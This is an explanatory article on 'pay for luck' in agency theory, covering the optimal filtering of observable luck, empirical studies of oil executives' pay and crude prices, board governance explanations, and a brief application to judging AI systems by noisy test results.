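# Pay for luck: how principals reward and blame agents for events outside their control, from oil executives to AI systems

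## Why theory says that pay should not depend on visible luck

Pay for luck is pay that rises or falls with events that the recipient did not cause and that whoever sets the pay can see. The usual example is the chief executive of an oil company whose bonus grows when the world price of crude goes up. The higher price raises the company's earnings, but the executive did not cause it, and the directors who approve the bonus can look it up. The same situation arises wherever one party judges another by results, as when a club judges its coach, a head office judges a division, or a developer judges an AI system by its test scores.

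Economists analyse such cases with agency theory, which took shape in the 1970s. It describes a relationship between a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, who acts for the principal. The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström built much of the theory. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), gives as examples an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. In each case the principal cannot fully see what the agent does.

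### Hidden action and risk

The principal sees a result, such as a year's profit, that depends partly on the agent's conduct and partly on things outside the agent's control. Economists usually call the conduct "effort", though Holmström warns against taking the word literally, since it covers anything that is a burden to the agent and benefits the principal. Because the principal cannot observe effort, she cannot write a contract that pays for it directly, a problem economists call moral hazard.

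A fixed salary gives the agent no financial reason to do more than he would anyway. Pay that depends on results gives him one, but it also makes his income depend on chance. Most people dislike that and accept a risky income only if it is higher on average than a safe one, so the principal pays for the risk. A stronger link between pay and results brings more effort but also more risk, and the theory is largely about how strong to make the link.

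The trade-off disappears in a few special cases. An agent who does not mind risk can in effect rent the business from the principal, paying a fixed fee and keeping everything it earns. If the principal can measure every outside influence on the result, she can subtract their effects and work out exactly what the agent did.

In the basic theory, the best contract can be one that no employer uses. The economist James Mirrlees showed that when chance follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by paying a flat wage and punishing only extremely bad results, but very severely. This works because a disastrous result is far more likely after low effort than after high effort. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gives the agent more freedom, letting him act repeatedly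 and see how things are going. If chance is also normally distributed and his dislike of risk does not change as he gets richer, the best pay rule is a straight line, meaning a fixed amount plus a constant share of the total. Holmström illustrates this with a salesperson who earns a bonus for hitting a monthly target and can watch her running total. Once she has hit the target, or can no longer reach it, she pushes sales into the next month. A constant commission gives her the same reason to make one more sale on every day of the month.

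### The performance equation and the optimal pay rule

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000), in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, apply this model to chief executives and split chance into a part that shareholders can see and a part that they cannot. They write performance as

p = a + d·o + u

Here p is the firm's performance and a is the agent's action. The term o is observable luck, such as the price of crude for an oil company, and d is the strength of its effect on performance. The term u is unobservable noise, meaning everything else that moves the result and that nobody can measure separately from the action. The optimal pay rule is

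s = α + β(p − d·o) = α + β(a + u)

where s is pay, α is the fixed part, and β is the agent's share of each unit of performance that counts. The principal subtracts the effect of observable luck before she applies the share. This subtraction is called filtering.

To see why filtering is best, let the principal put any weight she likes on o, including none. Call that weight γ, so that pay is s = α + βp + γo. Substituting the performance equation gives

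s = α + βa + (βd + γ)o + βu

If effort costs the agent c·a²/2, each further unit costs him more than the one before. One more unit adds β to his pay and c·a to his costs, so he stops where the two are equal, at a = β/c. Neither o nor γ appears in this result, because a high oil price makes him richer without changing what an extra unit of effort earns him.

The agent values a risky income s at its average minus ½·r·Var(s), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. If the two kinds of chance are independent, the variance of his pay is (βd + γ)²·Var(o) + β²·Var(u). The first term cannot be negative, so the principal does best to make it zero by setting γ = −βd, which is the pay rule above. Effort stays the same and the agent carries less risk, so he will accept the job for lower average pay.

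It remains to choose the share β, and Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, teaches the derivation in a few lines. Raising β slightly raises effort by 1/c times as much. Each extra unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent β, so the gain is (1 − β)/c. The same rise in β increases the charge for risk by r·σ²·β, where σ² is the variance of whatever chance remains in the performance measure. Setting the gain equal to the charge gives

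β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

The share lies between 0 and 1. It is smaller when the agent is more averse to risk, when effort gets harder more quickly as the agent does more, and when the measure is noisier.

### A worked example

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that r = 1 and c = 0.01, so r·c = 0.01. Unobservable noise has a variance of 100, and observable luck adds another 300. A principal who filters out the luck faces a variance of 100, so her best share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A principal who does not filter faces a variance of 400, so her best share is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Effort is β/c, which is 50 with filtering and 20 without. If the principal could see the agent's action and pay for it directly, effort would be 100 and the surplus, meaning output less the costs of effort and risk, would be 50.

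| Pay rule | Share β | Variance | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck filtered | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Luck left in, best share for that case | 0.2 | 400 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Luck left in, share kept at 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | −12.5 |

A principal who leaves luck in the agent's pay and adjusts sensibly will weaken the incentive and get 60% less effort than she could have. She does worse if she leaves luck in and keeps the strong incentive, as in the last row. She then gets the effort, but the agent's risk costs more than the effort is worth, so she would be better off paying a flat salary, with no incentive and a surplus of zero.

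The prediction of zero pay for luck depends on the form of the equation, in which action and luck simply add up. But luck can also change what the right action is. An oil company should drill more when oil prices are high, and an executive whose pay ignores the price entirely has less reason to get that decision right. Holmström thinks that filtering out luck is warranted in many cases, but that boards should in general not remove oil prices from oil executives' pay, "at least fully", because doing so would distort investment. To filter out luck, the principal also has to know d, the effect of the luck on the result, and not just the luck itself.

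### The informativeness principle

The advice to filter follows from a more general result that does not need straight-line contracts. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that when a principal already pays on a result x, a further signal y is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given x. Economists call this the informativeness principle. "Valuable" means that some contract using both signals makes principal and agent both better off than any contract using x alone. Steven Shavell independently showed the "if" half.

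The mathematical condition is short. The signal y is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y, given effort e, splits into two factors:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e)·h(y | x)

The second factor does not contain e, so once the principal knows the result, the probability of each value of y no longer depends on what the agent did.

The best contract pays more for outcomes that are more probable if the agent works hard, relative to how probable they are if he slacks. A statistician would weigh evidence of hard work in the same way. Holmström remarks that this is odd, because the principal in the model has nothing to infer. She designed the contract and knows that it makes hard work the agent's best choice. But the agent compares the same probabilities when he decides whether to work, so pay that tracks the evidence gives the most incentive for a given amount of risk.

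A signal can add information by bearing directly on the agent's action, as a supervisor's report does, or by bearing on the part of the result that is due to chance, as observable luck does. The price of crude alone is no evidence of how well an oil executive worked, but it helps a principal interpret the company's profit. Suppose that profit is 60. If the price of crude added 40, the executive's action and the remaining noise account for only 20. If the price reduced it by 40, they account for 100. The profit is much stronger evidence of effort in the second case, but a principal who ignores the price cannot tell the two cases apart.

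A good contract can therefore depend on something the agent does not control. For example, the oil price enters the executive's pay formula with a minus sign, which removes a part of profit that the executive did not control either. Such a contract seems to breach the accountants' controllability principle, which holds that managers should answer only for what they can control. Holmström regards the two as compatible if the principle means that pay should rest on the most informative measure available.

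Holmström's 1979 article gives the example of a repairman who looks after a machine. The machine can fail because of parts he maintains or because of a part he cannot control. If the owner can find out which part failed, she can write a better contract, in which the repairman earns more for the same running time when the faulty part was not his. In a more extreme case, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The harvest then contains no evidence about the farm workers' work, so they should bear no more of the loss than they would under an ordinary agreement to share risk.

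The principle also shows when to ignore a measure. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence of carelessness, and the size of the loss adds no further evidence. An insurer who does not mind risk should charge the householder a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large it is.

If a signal is informative and costs nothing to collect, the best contract gives it some weight, though only a small one if the signal is very noisy. However, Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the parties have restricted themselves to simple contracts, such as linear ones. The proof also relies on a shortcut, which is to check only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort. In *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb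 show that the principle can fail where that shortcut is invalid. The shortcut is valid in the worked example above, because with an effort cost of c·a²/2 the agent has a single best level of effort, so only small changes need checking.

### Using other agents to measure luck

Often the principal knows that a shock has hit everyone but has no measure of it. She may still have the results of other agents who faced the same conditions. Relative performance evaluation compares an agent's results with theirs to cancel out the shared luck.

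Suppose that the luck in the worked example, with variance 300, is common to a whole industry and cannot be observed directly, and that each firm also has its own noise with variance 100. If the principal can see one comparable firm, she does best to subtract 75% of its result, because subtracting all of it would add too much of that firm's noise. The variance of her measure then falls from 400 to 175, the best share rises from 0.2 to about 0.36, and effort rises from 20 to about 36. If she uses the average of ten comparable firms, the variance falls to about 110 and effort reaches about 48, close to the 50 she would get by measuring the luck directly.

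*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1981) showed that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless". Holmström points out in his lecture that competition can also do harm, because agents who work together may stop cooperating, or may collude, once their pay depends on beating one another.

### Luck that nobody can measure

The prediction concerns only observable luck. The pay rule s = α + β(a + u) still includes the noise u. If u happens to be +10 and β is 0.5, the agent receives 5 more than his work earned. The principal cannot separate u from a, so she can stop paying for u only if she stops paying for a. Every agent whose pay depends on results therefore gains and loses from unobservable noise, even under the best possible contract. Bertrand and Mullainathan write in a footnote that, given the randomness of the world, chief executives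 and almost everybody else will end up being rewarded for this kind of luck.

To show a departure from the simple theory, a researcher has to find a shock that the board could see, that the executive did not cause, and that changed the executive's pay anyway. Evidence that some executives got rich through luck does not show that their boards did anything wrong.

### From pay to judgement

Principals also judge agents without setting their pay, and psychologists have studied a related error in such judgments. Outcome bias is giving a decision's outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical choices to 20 students and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The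 average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient had died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions, including the odds. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found this effect.

The second half of the definition matters because outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably learn something from a bad result, and that if the judge knows only that an accident happened, a bad decision is a sensible first guess. The error is to give the outcome extra weight when the judge already has all the relevant information. The informativeness principle applies the same distinction to contracts.

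Both ideas apply to evaluating AI systems, and in particular their alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. An evaluator sees results, such as a test score, a task done well, or a security test that ended in a break-in. Some causes of these results, such as the hardware or the set-up of the test, lie outside the system's conduct and can be measured.

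Only part of the theory of pay applies to AI systems. Filtering luck out of an executive's pay helps because executives dislike risk and must be paid more on average to accept volatile pay. An AI system doesn't need this extra pay, so r = 0 and the formula gives β = 1 however noisy the results are. Visible luck in the reward then leaves the principal no worse off. The argument from information still applies, however. Suppose that an evaluator's uncertainty about some trait of a system has a variance of 100, and that results reflect the trait plus the same luck and noise as in the worked example. If she filters out the luck, her best estimate should move by half of any surprise in the results. If she cannot filter it out, her estimate should move by only a fifth. If she can see the luck but doesn't subtract it, and still moves her estimate by half, a lucky shock worth 20 points raises her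 opinion of the system by 10 points, even though the system did nothing to cause the shock.

The theory does not settle whether evaluators of AI systems will subtract visible luck or will credit alignment for good luck and blame it for bad, because that depends on how people behave. Boards of directors have faced a similar choice for decades with money at stake. Their record is evidence about evaluators only by analogy, since a board sets pay and an evaluator forms an opinion.

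## Oil company executives and the price of crude

The oil industry is a good place to check whether boards filter visible luck out of pay, because the price of crude drives so much of its companies' results. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in the published version of their work (2001). They collected the pay of the chief executives of the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994, a sample of 827 company-years (one company in one year).

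### Why the price of crude is a good measure of luck

The big swings in the price of crude in those years began outside the United States. The price soared between 1979 and 1981, when output fell in the countries of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. It collapsed after Saudi Arabia decided in late 1985 to raise production. American chief executives had no say in either event, and each was large enough to change the profits of the whole industry.

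Most other researchers who look for pay for luck measure luck by the average performance of a company's industry. Davis and Hausman, in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?*, a later study of American oil and gas companies, describe two problems with this measure. The results depend on which companies the researcher counts as part of the industry, and a large company can affect the value of its rivals, which makes their average performance partly its own doing. The price of crude avoids both problems because a world market sets it. Few other commodities would work as well, since American producers influence the price of natural gas and the price of coal moves too little.

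### The two-stage method

Bertrand and Mullainathan first predict each company's performance in each year from the price of crude. Predicted performance is high when oil is expensive and low when it is cheap, regardless of what the chief executive did. They then measure how pay moves with predicted performance and compare the result with an ordinary estimate of how pay moves with actual performance.

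If boards filter completely, pay does not respond to the predicted part of performance and the second-step estimate is zero. If boards do not filter at all, a dollar from the price of crude raises the executive's pay as much as any other dollar, and the two estimates should be about the same. An estimate in between suggests partial filtering.

Economists call this technique instrumental variables, and the price of crude is the instrument. With only one instrument, the estimate is the instrument's effect on pay divided by its effect on company value. Suppose that when the price rises by 10%, the average company's value rises by 8% and its chief executive's pay by 2%. Pay then rises by 0.25% for each 1% of value that came from the price. The method assumes that the price affects pay only through performance. If expensive oil also raises pay in another way, for example by giving executives more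 work, the estimate will include that effect too.

A single regression of pay on both performance and the price of crude is easy to misread, because the coefficient on the price measures how pay varies with the price when performance is held constant. Suppose two companies both earn 60, one in a year when oil was expensive and the other in a year when it was cheap. The second did better, since it had less help from the price. A board that filters out luck will pay the second company's chief executive more, so the price should have a negative coefficient. A board that does not filter looks only at the 60 and pays both the same, so the coefficient is zero. A zero coefficient therefore means that luck does affect pay, through its effect on performance.

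Measurement error can also make boards seem to filter out luck less than they do. Profit is a rough measure of how a company did. If it misses part of the company's gain from high oil prices, the oil price picks up that part in the regression, and its coefficient rises towards zero or above.

### What Bertrand and Mullainathan found

They measured performance by accounting return, which is profit relative to the company's assets, and by shareholder wealth, which is what the company's owners have gained or lost on the stock market.

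| Measure of performance | Effect on pay, all changes in performance | Standard error | Effect on pay, changes due to the price of crude | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting return | 0.82 | 0.16 | 2.15 | 1.04 |
| Shareholder wealth | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The first row shows the percentage increase in pay for each one-percentage-point rise in the accounting return, and the second shows the percentage increase for each 1% rise in shareholder wealth. On both measures, the chief executives earned more when the price of crude improved their companies' results. The estimate for luck is at least close to the estimate for performance in general.

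The data are good evidence that some luck got into pay, but weak evidence about how much, because the standard errors for luck are large. A true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so for shareholder wealth the effect of luck could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.68. This range only just excludes zero, the value predicted if boards filter out luck completely. It includes 0.38, the general figure, which is what no filtering would produce. It also includes values that would mean boards filter out nine-tenths of the luck, and others that would mean they pay nearly twice as much for luck as for performance in general.

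The same applies to the accounting return, where the range runs from about 0.1 to 4.2. The estimate of 2.15 is more than twice the general estimate of 0.82, but this does not show that boards prefer luck to good management, because the range contains 0.82. Errors in a company's reported profit also widen the gap. They pull the general estimate towards zero but hardly affect the estimate for luck, because the first step keeps only the part of profit that follows the oil price.

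The estimates are imprecise because the data contain little variation in luck. All 51 companies faced the same crude price in any given year, so the 827 company-years include only 18 yearly prices.

### A second study with more companies

Davis and Hausman repeated the test on a later period, 1992 to 2016, with a larger sample. They studied the five highest-paid executives at each of 78 American companies that explore for and produce oil and gas, a total of 934 executives and 4,673 observations. They left out companies that also refine oil, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, because higher crude prices can raise or lower a refiner's margins. By this time hydraulic fracturing had transformed the industry, companies were using more stock options, and regulators required them to disclose more about pay.

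In the first step, a 10% rise in the price of crude went with a 9.9% rise in a company's market value, which suggests that the companies did little to insure themselves against changes in the price. In the second step, pay rose by 1.9% (standard error 0.5) for every 10% that the price added to market value, compared with 2.9% (standard error 0.4) for a 10% rise in market value from any cause. Both calculations allow for lasting differences between companies, the growth of the economy, unemployment and a steady trend in pay. Since market value moves almost one for one with the price of crude, a 10% rise in the price also goes with about 2% more pay. In a typical year the price moved by about 30%, which changed the average executive's pay by about $180,000.

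The estimate for luck is lower than the general one, but the difference could be due to chance, so Davis and Hausman cannot rule out that boards did no filtering. They also roughly estimate how much boards filtered, using a regression of pay on market value and the price of crude. The coefficients are 0.31 on market value and −0.12 on the price. Complete filtering would require a coefficient of about −0.31 on the price, so boards seem to have removed about 40% of the luck and paid executives for the other 60%. Executives still earned more when the price of oil rose, despite the negative coefficient. A 10% rise increased their pay by about 3.1% through market value and reduced it by 1.2% through the price term, which leaves the 1.9% found by the other method.

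The 40% figure depends on which oil price is used. Davis and Hausman normally use the December price, because they measure market value at the end of the year. In the appendix to their working paper (2018), they also try the average price over the year, and the effect of luck rises from 0.19 to 0.31, slightly more than the general figure of 0.29. On that measure, boards did not filter out luck. The appendix results for accounting returns resemble those of Bertrand and Mullainathan. A rise in the return on assets has nearly twice the effect on pay when it comes from the price of crude.

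The larger sample still has only 25 prices, so the estimate depends on how the researcher separates the effect of the price from slow changes in pay. With controls for the companies' spending and staff, the effect of luck is 0.13, and it hardly changes when Davis and Hausman drop the economic controls or compare executives only with themselves in other years. But when they allow the trend in pay to curve instead of following a straight line, the effect falls to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.05. This sensitivity to the trend is the weakest point of the study, although the difference from 0.13 is not statistically significant and a curved trend may remove some of the true effect, because the price of crude itself rose for years and then fell.

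Estimates for other industries provide a check on whether the oil and gas result reflects something that happened to all executives. The effect of the price of crude on pay was 0.19 in oil and gas production, compared with 0.01 in manufacturing outside the energy sector and between 0.03 and 0.04 in services. Utilities are an exception, with a statistically significant effect of 0.13. That may be because their own business depends on energy prices, or because the controls miss something.

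### Do high prices make executives work harder?

When oil prices are high, executives may have more to do, because there are more wells worth drilling, more money to invest and more staff to manage. If boards raise pay in those years to get more work from executives, or because the work is worth more, the extra pay is not a reward for luck.

Davis and Hausman test this by looking at the companies' employment and capital spending. When the price of oil rises, a company that wants to produce more will hire more workers and spend more on equipment. Under standard assumptions about production, it will increase all its inputs in the same proportion, including the work of its executives. Employment and capital spending therefore indicate how much more executive work the company needs. If that need explained the extra pay, the effect of luck should disappear once the researchers hold employment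 and capital spending constant.

The effect falls from 0.19 to 0.15 with a control for employees, to 0.14 with a control for capital spending, and to 0.13 with both. More flexible controls reduce it to 0.11. About a third of the original effect is consistent with companies buying more of everything, and the rest needs another explanation. The effect is about as large when the researchers follow the same individuals over time, so it does not come from companies hiring more expensive people in good years.

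The control may remove too little, because it assumes that executives' work grows in step with the workforce and the budget. Deciding to open a new field may take much more of a chief executive's attention than running an old one. Davis and Hausman accept that executives may be most valuable when a company is growing. But in *As Luck Would Have It*, a summary for general readers, they point out that a company may need a great executive most when it has to survive low oil prices.

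The control may also remove too much. Executives decide how much to spend on wells, and boards often reward them for producing more oil. If high oil prices lead to a larger budget, which then leads to a bonus, the executive has still gained from the price, but that gain no longer shows up as an effect of luck.

### Which parts of pay moved

Davis and Hausman next divided pay into its parts, still controlling for employees and capital spending. The table gives the change in each part when the price of crude raises a company's market value by 10%. For each part, it includes only executives who received some of that kind of pay that year.

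| Part of pay | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | −0.5% | 0.2 |
| Shares and stock options, valued when granted | 0.8% | 0.9 |
| Bonuses | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| Other incentive payments | 5.6% | 1.5 |
| Other pay, such as benefits | 2.1% | 1.0 |

The effect is strongest in bonuses and other incentive payments, over which boards usually have the most discretion, while salaries hardly moved. This is partly because annual bonuses often depend on production and the value of the company's reserves, and longer-term payments often depend on shareholder returns, all of which tend to rise with the price of crude. Some companies compare their returns with those of competitors, which would remove the shared luck, but most boards also adjust the final figure by judgement and may undo the comparison.

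The small figure for shares and options is surprising, since they make up more than half of average pay. It is small because Davis and Hausman value them on the day of the award, which leaves out anything the executive gains afterwards as the share price follows the price of crude. When they instead count options at what they were worth when the executive used them, the effect of luck on total pay rises from 0.13 to 0.48. Part of that rise is automatic, because an option to buy shares at a fixed price is worth more when the shares go up. It is still pay for luck in the theory's sense, because a board could have written options whose purchase price moved with crude or with competitors' shares.

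### Executives below the chief, and the make-up of the board

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked only at chief executives. Davis and Hausman found nearly the same effect for chiefs, at 0.15, and for the other four executives, at 0.13. Those four include finance directors, heads of operations and general counsel, who have quite different skills. If high oil prices made one talent more valuable, such as judging where to drill, there would be little reason to expect the top lawyer's pay to rise as much as the chief's. High prices could still make every senior job more demanding.

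Davis and Hausman also tested whether the effect of luck on pay depends on who sits on the board. According to the skimming view, executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay, so they should profit more from luck where the board is less independent. Davis and Hausman measured independence by the share of the top five executives who are not directors, and by the share of directors who are neither employees nor otherwise connected to the company. On both measures, the effect of luck was larger at companies with more insiders on the board. On a nine-member board made up entirely of insiders, replacing one of them with an outsider was associated with an 11% smaller effect of luck on total pay.

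This result is much less certain than the main one. Davis and Hausman estimated four versions of the relationship, and all have the expected sign, but only the effect of independent directors on bonuses and other cash incentives is statistically significant. Companies also choose their own directors, so those with many insiders may differ in other ways that affect pay. Davis and Hausman checked that company size does not explain the pattern, but they do not claim to have shown that insiders cause it.

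They also found that pay rose more with a rising price of crude than it fell with a falling one.

### Oil executives' pay since 2021

Davis and Hausman's data end in 2016. The price of crude crashed during the 2020 pandemic and soared in 2022 and again in 2026. Evidence on pay in these years comes mainly from journalists and campaign groups, who report what executives received without separating the effect of the oil price from the effect of the executives' own actions.

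Reuters' *Energy sector's COVID recovery turns into massive CEO payday* analyzes the share awards that 20 American oil and gas companies gave their chief executives in 2020. The companies first valued the awards at $187 million, but the shares were worth nearly $500 million when the executives received them in 2023. In the meantime, the industry had laid off workers, closed refineries and cut investment. Investors and academics told Reuters that such awards tie pay too closely to swings in oil and gas prices. This criticism is consistent with the gap Davis and Hausman found between the value of options when they were awarded and when they were used. But the figures do not show how much of the gain came from oil and gas prices, since share prices in general also recovered from the pandemic, and some companies will have managed the recovery better than others.

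After the record profits of 2022, the financial think tank Carbon Tracker raised the same concern in *Are oil and gas execs deserving of a windfall?*, arguing that pay policies may reward market conditions more than executives' performance. It has since examined the 2023 pay plans of 30 of the world's largest oil and gas companies, and it wants such plans to reward value instead of growth in output. Production targets are one way that high oil prices raise bonuses.

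Single cases are harder to interpret. *Oil and gas CEO pay rose in 2022 as worker pay fell*, an article by the campaign group BailoutWatch, reports that Chevron's chief executive, Michael Wirth, was paid $23.6 million in 2022, 146 times the pay of the company's median worker, up from 123 times the year before. The ratio would also rise if the median worker earned less, so it is a poor measure of how much Wirth gained from the price of oil.

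According to Tények's *Háborús nyerészkedés* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on the Guardian, the pay of Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, rose from £8.6 million to about £13.7 million in 2025. Shell's adjusted profit fell that year from $23.7 billion to $18.5 billion, the third fall in a row. Share awards tied to longer-term targets made up £9.1 million of his pay, and Shell's share price had risen by more than 30% since he took over in 2023. The pay was for a period before the conflict in the Middle East pushed crude above $100 a barrel, although the Hungarian headline calls it war profiteering. Long-term awards pay out years after the board grants them, so a single year's pay can be a poor guide to that year's luck.

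The price shock of 2026 will provide a better test. *ExxonMobil, Chevron profits soar amid Middle East energy disruption* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged $104 a barrel in the second quarter, against $68 a year earlier. ExxonMobil's profit doubled to $14.5 billion, and its chief executive, Darren Woods, said that the quarter was "shaped by disruption, but defined by execution". Chevron's profit rose almost fivefold to $12.1 billion, which the company attributed mainly to higher prices and margins, along with reliable operations and higher sales. Its production had grown by 20%, partly because it had bought a competitor, Hess.

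The gains continued in the third quarter. Associated Press' *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong output* (2026) reports that ExxonMobil's shares rose 64% over 12 months, so an executive who held $10 million of them at the start would have $16.4 million at the end. The companies will not publish their executives' 2026 pay until 2027. Their boards will have to judge how much of the year's profit came from the price of oil, and both that price and each company's oil output are on record.

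## Why boards of large companies might pay for luck

Because oil is only one industry with one source of luck, Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their test on 792 large American corporations from 1984 to 1991. They also used this sample to study why boards pay for luck, a question economists still debate.

### Exchange rates and industry averages

Bertrand and Mullainathan's first new measure of luck was the exchange rate. When the dollar falls, imports cost more in the United States, and American companies that compete with them earn more, although their chief executives have no influence on currencies. The researchers used a separate exchange rate for each industry, because a company with Japanese rivals depends on a different currency from one with German rivals. One industry can therefore have good luck in the same year that another has bad luck, whereas every company in the oil data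 faced the same price. This variation means the researchers can allow for anything that raised all executives' pay in a given year and still see the effect of luck.

The second measure was the average performance of each company's industry that year. It covers companies that neither produce oil nor compete with imports.

With both measures, pay rose about as much for a dollar of performance that came from luck as for a dollar from any source. The true effect of luck may be larger, because the data include the options a company granted each year but not changes in the value of options the executive already held.

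The industry average is the weakest of their measures of luck, because an executive may be able to influence it. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite four ways, listed by the economists Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy. An executive whose pay falls when rivals do well can sabotage them, or collude with them so that nobody tries too hard. He can get the board to compare his company with weaker ones. His company's production may directly affect other companies' results. Separately, an industry may be profitable partly because its executives have avoided a price war, in which case its average partly reflects their actions. A board could therefore have good reasons not to subtract the industry average when setting pay. These objections do not apply to exchange rates or the price of crude, and the results for those measures were similar.

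### The skimming view and the make-up of boards

According to the skimming view, chief executives gain control of their pay by filling the board with friends. They take as much as they can without running short of company funds, angering activist shareholders or attracting a takeover bid. These limits loosen when profits rise, whether from good management or from luck such as a weak currency, because there is more money to take and shareholders are less likely to complain.

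Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this view by checking whether boards that supervise their executives closely pay less for luck. They found the clearest effect for large shareholders, who have a lot of their own money at stake and so a strong reason to watch the chief executive. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23% and 33%. If a lucky year raises pay by 3% at a company with no such director, it would raise pay by between 2% and 2.3% at a similar company with one. They measured the reduction relative to the company's general pay for performance, so the result does not simply reflect boards that use less incentive pay.

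Large shareholders made more difference the longer the chief executive had been in office, as one would expect if executives gradually gain control of boards that nobody else is watching. Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked at the size of the board and the share of directors who work for the company, because large boards may find it harder to act together and insiders depend on the chief executive for their jobs. Better-governed companies generally paid less for luck on these measures too, but large shareholders on the board had the strongest effect.

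Bertrand and Mullainathan also tested whether boards reduce a chief executive's other pay when they grant options, a question that does not involve luck. A board that bargains properly should offset at least part of a $1 million option grant this way. At the time, companies did not have to record options as a cost, so options were an easy way to hide extra pay. Each additional large shareholder on the board increased the reduction by $30,000 to $50,000 for every $1 million of options. That is a small share of the grant, but it fits the idea that these directors bargain harder.

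The governance results show that some boards filter out part of the luck. They also count against the view that pay for luck is simply good policy, since the boards with the strongest reason to follow good policy reward luck less. But they do not prove that large shareholders caused the difference. Large shareholders may instead prefer to invest in companies whose executives have fewer other job offers or whose profits are easier to interpret. A stronger test would follow companies whose boards changed for reasons unrelated to pay.

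At least two-thirds of pay for luck remains when a company has an additional large shareholder, and the correlation also does not show how much of that remainder is skimming. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that both views are partly right. Compensation consultants told them that the consultant clearly answers to the chief executive at some clients and to the shareholders at others.

Later evidence on whether weak governance explains pay for luck is mixed. In *CEOs' Outside Employment Opportunities and the Lack of Relative Performance Evaluation*, Rajgopal, Shevlin and Zamora used five measures of weak governance at large American companies from 1993 to 2001. Boards filtered less luck out of pay when the chief executive also chaired the board and when the board met less often. The results for the number of executives on the board, and for executives with interlocking board seats, depended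 on the measure of luck. Davis and Hausman found more pay for luck at oil companies with more insiders on the board, though most of those estimates were imprecise.

### Pay may follow outside job offers

The main rival explanation is that luck changes what an executive could earn elsewhere. When an industry does well, companies want more managers and offer them more money. A board that filtered out all the industry's luck would then pay its executives less than other companies were offering.

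Oyer's *Why Do Firms Use Incentives that Have No Incentive Effects?* (2000) shows when it makes sense to write a contract that ties pay to the company's fortunes. The model's two main assumptions are that employees' outside opportunities vary and that changing a contract is costly. If changing it cost nothing, the company could pay a flat wage and match any outside offer. In practice, matching offers means negotiating, finding out what each offer is worth and sometimes losing the employee. Pay that rises and falls with the company's fortunes avoids much of this trouble.

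The earlier pay rule can include this. Let k be the amount by which one unit of observable luck raises what other employers would pay. The company then has to pay

s = α + β(p − d·o) + k·o

The new term does not affect the executive's effort. If k equals β·d, the two luck terms cancel and the rule becomes s = α + βp. In that case, a board that filters luck out of the incentive and then matches the market will set pay exactly as a board that ignores luck would.

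Rajgopal and colleagues tested the theory by asking whether executives with better prospects elsewhere are paid more for luck. They measured talent in two ways. One was the number of articles in the major business press that mentioned the chief executive, with a median of 11 a year. The other was the company's return on assets over the previous three years, compared with the rest of its industry. Their main sample had 2,343 observations from 403 companies, each covering one chief executive in one year.

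Executives who scored higher on these measures gained more from luck. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained in step with the stock market, executives with the lowest scores gained $4.58, those with median scores gained $7.66, and those with the highest gained $9.56. When Rajgopal and colleagues measured luck by the industry's performance instead, the range was much narrower, from $8.00 to $9.25. The pattern remained when they controlled for their five governance measures.

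Fame is an imperfect measure of talent. More than 95% of a sample of the articles were neutral or favourable, so the measure probably doesn't mostly reflect scandals. But a famous chief executive may find it easier to dominate a board, and the governance measures might not capture that. "Pay" in this study also includes gains and losses on shares and options that the executive already owned, which follow the stock market without any decision by the board that year. These were very large for a few founders, such as Bill Gates. The average gain was $70 million but the median was $2.5 million, so Rajgopal and colleagues relied on a method that gives little weight to extreme cases.

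Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that a rise in the market value of executives should affect all companies, whether or not they have a large shareholder on the board, so outside offers don't explain why boards with large shareholders pay less for luck. The two explanations can both be true, since outside offers may account for the luck that even closely supervised boards pay for. In a later version of the paper, Oyer (2004) suggests that the theory is most useful for explaining the pay of employees below the top level, where many companies give out options that cannot plausibly affect anyone's effort.

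### Filtering may make rivals compete too hard

Boards usually measure shared luck by looking at rivals' results, and an executive who is paid to beat his rivals gains when they lose. Suppose a price cut would cost his company 2 in profit and its rival 5. He has no reason to make the cut if his bonus depends on his own company's profit, but he does if it depends on the difference between the two profits, which would improve by 3. If the rival pays its executive in the same way, both companies may cut prices, leaving both sets of shareholders worse off.

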